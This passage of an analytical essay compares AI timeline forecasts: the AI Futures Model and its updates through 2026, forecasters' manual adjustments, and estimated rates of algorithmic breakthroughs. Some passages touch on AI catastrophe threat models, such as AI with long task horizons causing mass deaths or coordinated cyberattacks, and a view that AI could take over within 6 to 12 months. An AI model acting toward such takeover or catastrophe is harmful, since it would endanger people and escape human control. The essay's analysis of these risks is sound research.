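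Lifland and Jurkovic later found a coding error too. Their program overstated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. Halfway to a superhuman coder, for example, it gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error moved the median by about nine months.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single simulation. It takes projections of a leading company's chips and staff and repeats the following steps through time:

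1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do.
2. Human and AI coding work, combined with compute for experiments, determine how much experimental work the company gets done.
3. That output multiplied by research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, gives research effort.
4. Research effort raises software efficiency through the equation used above for Davidson's model, and the loop begins again.

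The time-horizon trend enters only once, to fix how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs.

As in other smooth Monte Carlo forecasts, any allowance for breakthroughs has to come from the spread of the inputs, some of which are extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs was three years, while Lifland's was about 125 years.

The early tail of the takeoff forecast depends heavily on one ratio, b, which is the time each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. The ratio applies after AI has fully automated research and counts only improvements in research taste. With Lifland's median inputs, b is 1.2, so progress slows. In 38% of runs b is below 1 and progress accelerates, and in 17% it is below 0.7, roughly the value in AI 2027. Ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first if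 b is 1.2, but only 3.2 times as long if b is 0.7. In the full model, growth in compute makes this difference smaller.

The choice of curve still mattered for the date of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median was 2029 with superexponential time horizons and 2034 with exponential ones. Starting the exponential curve from the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, gives 2030, which removes most of the difference. A modeller can represent the recent speed-up with a superexponential curve or with a faster exponential one, but using both at full strength would count it twice.

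### Kokotajlo's question about new paradigms

The model doesn't include Kokotajlo's idea of a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope, and the April and August 2026 updates didn't add it. In the baseline example, adding such a term raised the three-year chance only to 3% but more than doubled the chance of waiting more than ten years.

Two of Kokotajlo's other comments suggest why the omission might not matter much. One is that a smooth superexponential curve can stand in for a sudden shift, because nobody knows when the shift would come and the probability that it has already happened should therefore rise smoothly over time. This works for forecasting the date of one milestone, as long as the inputs have enough spread, but not for forecasting the path to it, because every individual run still approaches the milestone gradually. A government therefore can't use a model of this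 kind to learn how much warning it would get.

In the other comment, Kokotajlo finds it plausible that current AI is poor at learning continuously from experience and that it needs far more data than people do. But developers might be able to automate AI research without solving either problem, and the automated researchers would soon solve both. If so, breakthroughs are mostly a result of the feedback loop. But if the loop can't start until one of these problems is solved, the model gives too little probability to late dates.

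Kokotajlo also had doubts about how the model links dates to takeoff speed. Its runs with early dates tend to have fast takeoffs, since the same inputs produce both. Kokotajlo suspected that late dates might also bring extremely fast takeoffs, because companies would by then have accumulated a huge amount of compute, and the first methods to work would be inefficient and easy to improve. We should expect this pattern if the late runs are late because an idea is missing, but a single smooth trend does not easily produce it.

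### Adjustments made outside the model

The forecasters adjust the model's output percentiles by hand, and a breakthrough allowance would be easiest to add at this step. The next table lists these manual adjustments beside changes made inside the models.

| Change | Before | After | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected diminishing returns, first AI 2027 method (May 2025) | median August 2027 | 13 months later | Model error |
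| Later switch to superexponential growth, same method (May 2025) | median August 2027 | 5 months later | Change of regime |
| Exponential instead of superexponential horizons, Kokotajlo (December 2025) | median 2029 | median 2034 | Shape of the trend |
| Lifland's adjustment outside the model (December 2025) | median late 2030, 90th percentile 2062 | median mid-2032, 90th percentile 2085 | Model error and lack of data |
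| Kokotajlo's adjustment outside the model (December 2025) | median 2029 | median 2030 | General caution |
| Halstead's adjustment outside the model (August 2026) | 70% by January 2030 | 60% by January 2030 | Mostly model error |

Lifland's two main reasons for the later dates were unknown faults in the model and the possibility that training data will run short. Neither is an allowance for a sudden algorithmic advance. Experience supported the first reason. Lifland had moved the AI 2027 model's median from December 2028 to 2030 on instinct, and by late 2025 the later date looked better. A milestone that depends on an undiscovered idea would also lengthen the late tail of the forecast, but Lifland didn't list that separately.

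Kokotajlo was the only one to extend both tails deliberately. After moving everything back a year, he raised the chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 to 9% and kept a 6% chance that AGI still doesn't exist in 2050.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Halstead also lowered the probability for 2030. Companies were spending more on chips than the model assumed, which Halstead took as a reason to expect faster progress. But Halstead also thought that getting AI to work reliably and honestly might slow progress, and that unknown factors should make the median later.

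Halstead limited the length of takeoff with explicit rules. Each run gets a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. A quarter of runs also get a minimum of six months, to allow for research steps that can't be rushed. The maximum halves the probability of takeoffs longer than five years, and the minimum removes a quarter of those shorter than six months. A forecaster could add jumps in the same way, by giving a random share of runs a sudden advance, without rewriting the model.

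Most of these corrections assume that unknown factors will cause delay. This is reasonable because a project with many necessary steps has more ways to hit an obstacle than to find a shortcut. But it can leave the forecast with little probability on early dates.

Lifland's final distribution was already so wide that a jump term would add little. Measured from the end of 2025, it has a 10th percentile of 1.5 years, a median of 6.5 and a 90th percentile of 59. If all the spread below the median came from an uncertain growth rate, the growth rate's log standard deviation would be 1.14, compared with 0.3 in the baseline example. With that much spread, the baseline gives a 26% chance of reaching the milestone within three years. Adding 30× jumps once a decade, with compensation, lowers it to 24%.

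### The updates of 2026

The corrections to the AI 2027 model moved its forecast for a superhuman coder three to five years later, much more because of better modelling than new data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, reduced the required 80% time horizon from three years to one.

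Reducing the requirement to a third makes the date about six months earlier at the new doubling time, the same effect as a sudden threefold jump in time horizons. Modellers usually account for a surprise in a smooth model this way, by changing an input after the fact, so the earlier probabilities did not include the possibility of that surprise.

The August update relied less on time horizons and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20×. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 18 months.

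The choice of curve therefore moves this forecast by three months, compared with three years in the first AI 2027 method. That answers much of titotal's objection, since the curve can bend less over four doublings than over sixteen. The new weakness is the measurement of uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4×, while an earlier METR experiment with programmers found 1.04× to 1.2×. METR considered its own result too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

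The same update added a delay for training a new model to use a software improvement. Earlier versions had left this training time out. Including it makes very fast takeoffs less likely, as a delay did in the jump model.

Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident because uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is some evidence for the estimate of required effective compute, the input that each method sets. It isn't evidence about breakthroughs, because all three methods use the same simulation, in which progress is smooth.

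In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) provide a check from outside the simulation by comparing measured progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and by July their preliminary estimate was 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. This is a different measure, but few people would have predicted the November estimate from the February figure.

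### Filtering the runs in November

After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing simulation and discarded the runs that didn't match the new evidence. They mainly forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Among the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median arrival date was February 2027.

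That date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore further acceleration, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters settled on 2027 as the likely year, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

Filtering is a legitimate way to apply Bayes's rule, but the resulting dates depend on the shape of the input distributions' tails, which the modellers had least reason to get right. Even in Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs would pass the first test, and those runs have inputs that the forecasters considered unlikely.

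Filtering the runs also can't recover an explanation that none of them contains. Suppose a forecaster in August had given 10% weight to a second model, in which a temporary jump had a 25% chance of producing a speed-up like the one METR measured, and the rest to the smooth model, in which the chance of such a speed-up was 4%. After the observation, the second model would have a weight of 41%, and many of its runs would return to the old pace. METR had reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so 25% may be far too high. Still, a surprise this large can make explanations with small initial weights important.

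Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, the simpler extrapolations seem at least as trustworthy as the February date.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step in the model, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches experts in every field. The model treats this step as one more stage of AI research. People with long timelines often think it depends on collecting data in fields outside AI, which faster AI research doesn't provide. METR measured only the automation of AI research, so its report is no evidence about that step. Davidson likewise updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

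If the later step needs a missing idea, the disagreement is about whether automated researchers would find it faster. At λ = 0.1 per year, the median wait for the idea is 6.9 years. If automation raised λ to 1 per year, the median wait would fall to about eight months.

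## The odds forecasters put on a breakthrough

The simulation models have no arrival rate for breakthroughs, but several forecasters have stated one in essays, along with odds that AI will soon become very powerful. We can calculate whether the odds follow from the rate. Mostly they don't, because the forecasters also allow for other ways AI could become very powerful soon and for errors in their own arguments.

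### A 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of fast copies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that November in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He took the prediction to require full or nearly full automation of AI research, and gave it a probability of about 6%.

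Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027 to see what the prediction implied. In the resulting timeline, the engineering tasks AI can do grow from an hour and a half long in October 2025 to two weeks long in June 2026. That is 5.7 doublings in eight months, or one every six weeks, compared with one every seven months in METR's long-run trend. Greenblatt thought that powerful AI this soon would probably need an algorithmic breakthrough, and that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happen closer to once every ten years than once every couple of years.

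Greenblatt didn't calculate the 6% from that rate, but we can compare them. From November 2025 to the end of April 2027 is 18 months, so at λ = 0.1 the chance of at least one breakthrough is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 1.5) = 13.9%

If three-quarters of the 6%, or 4.5 points, depends on a breakthrough, then about a third of all breakthroughs in the period would have to produce powerful AI before the deadline. If a breakthrough takes a year to have its effect, only those in the first six months could do so. The chance of a breakthrough in those six months is 4.9%, so nearly every such breakthrough would have to lead to powerful AI in time.

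The 6% therefore looks high for a rate of one breakthrough a decade. It also looks high by Laplace's rule, which gives a trend that has held for six years about an 18% chance of breaking in the next 18 months. If half of all breaks are upward, the chance of an upward break is about 9%, and most upward breaks would be much too small to count as a breakthrough. Part of the reason for the high figure is that Greenblatt gave some weight to the views of people with very short timelines, including Anthropic's leaders, so it isn't purely a judgement about breakthroughs.

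The 6% also fits oddly with a smooth trend. At the time, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at around 15%. If that 15% were spread at a constant rate over the whole period, 7.4% would fall in the first 18 months. A smooth-trend forecast would put far less there, because steady progress takes time to reach full automation. The early part of Greenblatt's forecast looks roughly like what random arrivals would produce, even though the argument for it is mostly about trends.

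### Whether a larger field has fewer breakthroughs

Greenblatt expects breakthroughs that push progress off its trend to become rarer as AI research grows, because of the law of large numbers. If a year's progress is the sum of many independent advances, it varies less relative to its average when there are more of them. If an average year has four equal advances arriving at random, the chance of eight or more, which would at least double the year's progress, is 5%. With an average of 16 advances, the chance of 32 or more is about 1 in 3,600.

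This is compatible with the idea that more researchers find more breakthroughs, because the two claims use different measures of a breakthrough. A 30× advance equals 3.1 years of progress when the trend is 3× a year, but only 1.5 years when it is 10× a year. A larger field could therefore find 30× advances more often while fewer of them stand out from the trend. A forecaster who uses Greenblatt's rate should define the size of a jump in years of progress and raise the multiple that counts as a jump if the trend speeds up.

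Greenblatt adds that the argument is weaker if research progress is fat-tailed, so that a few advances supply much of the total. With ordinary variation, the spread of yearly progress relative to its average falls as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of advances, so halving it takes four times as many. If the sizes instead follow a power law with a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, their variance is infinite and the relative spread falls only as

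n^(1/α − 1)

Halving the relative variation in total progress takes eight times as many advances at α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many at α = 1.1. When α is below 1, adding researchers doesn't smooth progress at all, because the largest advance always makes up a substantial share of the total.

The AI benchmark records that Erdil and Sevilla studied are less extreme. The sizes of the improvements roughly fit a lognormal distribution, which has a finite variance. With the spread Erdil and Sevilla measured, progress needs 2.7 times as many advances to be as smooth as it would be if every advance were the same size. The law of large numbers still applies to a lognormal distribution, but the data contain too few huge improvements to rule out a fatter tail.

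Researchers' lack of independence is probably a bigger problem. Researchers at different companies read the same papers, buy similar chips and copy each other's successes, so thousands of them may smooth out progress no better than a few dozen independent teams would.

### The forecasts for 2026 and what happened

A large jump seemed possible in 2025, when companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written that August, Greenblatt recalled that very fast progress might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen from a historical 210 days to about 135, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. This supported extrapolating the trend, as the November forecasts for 2026 mostly did.

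| Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes engineers at AI companies 1.75 times as productive (Greenblatt, November 2025) | Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times, on a different measure |
| 50% time horizon of about 16 hours (METR's trend, as Greenblatt extended it) | About 12 hours in February; METR's tasks became unreliable above 16 hours |
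| 50% time horizon of 24 hours (Cotra, January 2026) | As above |
| Full automation of research engineering (the timeline Greenblatt built to fit Anthropic's prediction) | AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training |

Cotra's January time-horizon forecasts looked too low within weeks. Starting from a horizon of about five hours, Cotra gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles for the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, an increase of more than half the doublings Cotra expected for the whole year. The estimate has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could be a lucky measurement, but Cotra (2026) still concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

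Productivity is harder to compare, because Greenblatt's median of 1.75 means that AI is as useful to a company as making its engineers work 1.75 times as fast, while the figure of 12 that Cotra cites comes from employees' impressions of their own work with internal models. Employees may exaggerate, but they would have to be overstating the figure nearly sevenfold for Greenblatt's median to be right. Greenblatt had given a 15% chance to a speed-up of more than tenfold, so the result was unlikely under that forecast but well within its range.

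Greenblatt's view of what such a speed-up would do has been more accurate. The November essay estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A year later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. The match is partly luck, since the staff reports cover more than engineering. But it helps explain how productivity could pass the fivefold gain that Greenblatt's aggressive timeline projected for September without full automation arriving when that timeline projected.

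Greenblatt had also written down in advance how he would change his forecast if progress was fast. If by June 2026 AI tripled engineers' speed and usually completed multi-week tasks inside AI companies, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. Staff at Anthropic were reporting a roughly fourfold gain by August, so the first condition may have been met. The second is doubtful, because AI was much better at some kinds of task than others.

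That unevenness was the main reason for Greenblatt's actual revision, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Greenblatt had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. By March the ratio looked more like 20. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep correcting its work until they pass, so one mistake rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt thought the task length at which the best public models succeed half the time was between a month and several years for these tasks.

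Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI research automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to about 26%. He cited several models that beat expectations, faster-than-exponential growth on easily checked tasks, and a large planned increase in training compute. None of these was a new algorithmic paradigm. The models' poor judgement about which experiments to run remained a serious weakness, and Greenblatt warned that his estimates were unstable and had shifted towards later dates over the previous week. He gave no new figure for early 2027 in the revision.

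In November, Lifland and colleagues went further, forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that below 50%, though "not so far under", and thinks many people are updating on evidence they should have used months earlier. Both base the case for early dates on faster growth and AI's help with research. A year earlier, Greenblatt had thought a date that early would probably require a breakthrough.

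### Five transformers in six months

*How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, from November 2025, estimates the chance of a much faster jump. Its author assumes that AI can't cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths, until it has a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The best models at the time had a horizon of about two hours, so they needed a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. At one doubling every six months, that would take five years. Reaching it in six months would require progress ten times as fast.

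The author measures this against the transformer, and values its efficiency gain at 10× to 50×, or 9 to 15 months of overall AI progress. Rounded to one year, the thousandfold increase needs five transformer-sized breakthroughs in six months. If they happen independently and once a decade, the expected number in half a year is 0.05, and

P(N ≥ 5) ≈ e^(−0.05) × 0.05⁵ / 120 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

The author calls this chance "very, very small" without calculating it. It is about 2.5 in a billion, but that figure depends heavily on how many jumps are required. At 3× a year, a gain of 10× to 50× takes 2.1 to 3.6 years. The author's figure of 9 to 15 months follows only if 3× is the growth from algorithms alone and algorithms account for a third of all progress. The author also doubts the result and suspects that AI would be more than a year behind without transformers.

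The required horizon is also uncertain. A reader objected that a catastrophe might take many years of labour in total without including any single task that takes a year. For example, AI with a horizon of a month, or even a week, might be able to carry out coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure. For each target horizon, the table assumes half a year of ordinary progress and shows how many jumps would be needed to cover the rest.

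| Target and size of jump | Jumps needed | Chance in six months at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year horizon, jumps worth 1 year | 5 | 2.5 in a billion |
| One-year horizon, jumps worth 2.1 years | 3 | 1 in 50,000 |
| One-year horizon, jumps worth 3.6 years | 2 | 1 in 830 |
| One-month horizon, jumps worth 1 year | 3 | 1 in 50,000 |
| One-week horizon, jumps worth 1 year | 2 | 1 in 830 |

The largest of these is only 0.12%, yet the author settles on about 3%. Part of the gap comes from dropping the assumption that breakthroughs are independent, since they share inputs and can help produce one another. Adding the self-excitation from the earlier clustering example raises the chance of five breakthroughs in six months from 2.5 in a billion to about 0.2%. Adding uncertainty over whether λ is 0.02 or 0.18 instead raises it only to about 20 in a billion.

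Most of the 3% comes instead from the chance of an AlphaFold-sized breakthrough in programming, which could automate AI research and might then lead to many transformer-sized advances in quick succession. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, brought at least five years of progress in its field within a short time, by the author's rough estimate. The author puts the chance of a breakthrough that large below 5% a year for any field where a computer can check answers, and slightly lower for programming because companies had already spent years on it without one. Over six months, that is at most about 2.5%.

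Automated research might still take too long, because companies would need time to reorganise around it and training runs can last months. The author therefore puts the chance of the thousandfold increase below 2%, then raises the estimate to about 3% to allow for unknown factors, such as time horizons being a poor guide to danger or growing faster than exponentially. A 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong, multiplied by a 20% chance of danger in that case, would add the extra percentage point. The final estimate depends on judgements about AlphaFold-sized jumps and about errors in the argument, and the five-jump calculation contributes almost nothing to it.

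The thousandfold increase did not appear in the following six months. But the rise from two hours to the 12 hours METR estimated in February took only about three months, and it amounts to 2.6 doublings, or 1.3 years of progress at the author's rate. If that estimate is right, AI gained roughly one transformer's worth of extra progress without any known invention comparable to the transformer.

### A new paradigm within three to five years

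Some sceptics think powerful AI is far away because it will require a new paradigm beyond language models. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and estimates how long it would take to arrive. The transformer appeared nine years earlier and modern deep learning 16 years earlier. The Lindy rule therefore gives a 25% chance of something as important as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of something as important as deep learning within about five.

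The result depends on how far back AI took its wrong turn. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries gives a wide range of answers.

| Most recent advance of the required importance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5.3 years | 16 years |
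| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander chooses 2017 and 2010 because the researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually say AI research went wrong with language models, and LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning. The argument works well against them, but someone who thinks AI needs an idea as basic as the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, can use the same rule to justify expecting a wait of decades. Alexander thinks AI is unlikely to need such a basic new idea because the human brain is a neural network.

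The list of past paradigms has a selection problem, because it includes only ancestors of today's language models. If the perceptron, deep learning and the transformer are the three comparable paradigms since 1957, the yearly rate λ is 3/69, or about 0.04, which gives a 12% chance of another within three years and 20% within five. Starting the count at deep learning gives two in 16 years, which raises the chances to 31% and 46%. A new paradigm's importance is also hard to see at first. The transformer, for example, began as a better way to translate text, and a method that people will later count as a paradigm may already exist.

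A new paradigm might not supply what is missing. If only a third of paradigms as important as the transformer would do so, the rule should count only a third of arrivals, which lowers the chance of a breakthrough within three years from 25% to 10%.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that companies could scale up a new paradigm quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building larger computers, which they now have. Reasoning training supports this argument, since OpenAI had a prototype by late 2023 and released o1 less than a year later. However, o1 built on an existing language model, while a replacement for the transformer might need new software, new training data and chips that suit it. Two years passed between the transformer paper and GPT-2, even though the idea was public. With a one-year delay, the chance of a new paradigm taking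 effect within three years is 18%, and with a two-year delay it is 10%.

Alexander's last argument is that companies have little reason to risk money on an alternative while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few months trying ideas that already exist, after which growth will continue from where it stopped. New paradigms would then arrive mainly when the old trend fails. Unlike the jumps in the Poisson model, they would make long delays less likely without making early dates much more likely. The argument assumes that a workable replacement will be ready when companies need it, which the sceptics doubt.

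Because of growth in the number of researchers, Alexander expects a new paradigm even sooner than the Lindy rule predicts, while Greenblatt expects a larger field to break its trend less often. Both could be right, because Alexander is counting important ideas and Greenblatt is counting ideas that make progress much faster than expected.

### The rates side by side

The next table converts each judgement into the constant yearly rate that would give the same odds.

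| Judgement | Stated odds | Equivalent rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough that breaks the trend (Greenblatt) | About one a decade | 0.10 |
| Powerful AI by early 2027 (Greenblatt) | 6% in 18 months | 0.04 |
| Thousandfold rise in time horizon | 3% in six months | 0.06 |
| AlphaFold-sized jump in a field with checkable answers | Below 5% in a year | Below 0.05 |
| Paradigm as important as the transformer (Alexander) | 25% in three years | 0.10 |
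| Paradigm as important as deep learning (Alexander) | 25% in 5.3 years | 0.05 |

The rates lie within a factor of about 2.5, but they describe different events. A thousandfold rise in time horizon within six months should be much rarer than a new transformer, yet its forecast rate is more than half as high. People may tend to give any dramatic but possible event a few percent, whatever the period. The forecasters' agreement on 0.1 isn't independent evidence, because they all draw on the same short history, in which the transformer is the main example.

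### The case for continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Google DeepMind bases its planning on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort change gradually. If this assumption holds, safety researchers can test precautions on slightly weaker systems before they need them.

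The continuity assumption rules out jumps in progress relative to inputs such as research effort, not relative to time. DeepMind also allows for AI automating research and speeding up progress, so years of progress could still happen in months. The acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with the assumption because AI was adding research effort, but a small team finding one idea worth five years of progress would violate it. In the baseline example, continuity removes the jumps that raised the three-year chance to 5%, but even without them the chance would be 44% if feedback doubled the growth rate.

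The *International AI Safety Report* is an assessment by about 100 experts, backed by some 30 governments. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, even over the coming months. The February 2026 edition treats a slowdown, steady growth and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030, and its example of dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up AI research. These three scenarios correspond to the regimes of a mixture model, but the report does not assign them probabilities.

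### The case for sudden jumps

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky bases his argument for jumps on human evolution. He points out that our brains are only a few times larger than those of other apes and have much the same structure, and that evolution had just a few million years to improve them, yet humans can do vastly more. He infers that modest changes in a mind's design can have very large effects, so gradual inputs needn't produce gradual results.

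Paul Christiano, a long-standing defender of gradual takeoff, has replied that evolution was not selecting apes for skill with technology. AI companies are trying to make each model more useful than the last, so they should find most of the intermediate steps. This reply is strong for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but weaker for an ability that has no visible benefit until several parts work together. Gradual progress can also be fast. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

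Byrnes gives a more specific mechanism in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects powerful AI to come from an undiscovered, fairly simple learning algorithm, like the one he believes the human brain uses. Language models get much of their ability from imitating human writing, while this algorithm would work things out for itself. Early versions might look useless beside a good language model and attract little money. Byrnes thinks that once they did something impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. A team of 100 could do 30 person-years of work in under four months.

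The usual objection is that new methods start out bad and improve in steps. Reasoning models were probably the biggest public advance of their period, yet progress from the first prototypes to strong models was fairly gradual. Companies also test ideas in small experiments first, which should give some warning. But steps that take a lot of research effort can happen quickly in calendar time. If Byrnes's estimate is too low by a factor of 30 and closing the gap takes 900 person-years, a company that moved 1,800 researchers onto the problem could do it in six months, provided they could work in parallel.

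Byrnes's argument affects the warning time more than the date. At 0.05 a year, the rate used earlier for Yudkowsky's new paradigm, the median wait for the algorithm is again 14 years, and the chance of finding it within three years is 14%. A forecaster who accepted this would predict a very short takeoff, with a long tail of late arrival dates. Benchmark trends for language models would be of little help because they measure progress on a different method.
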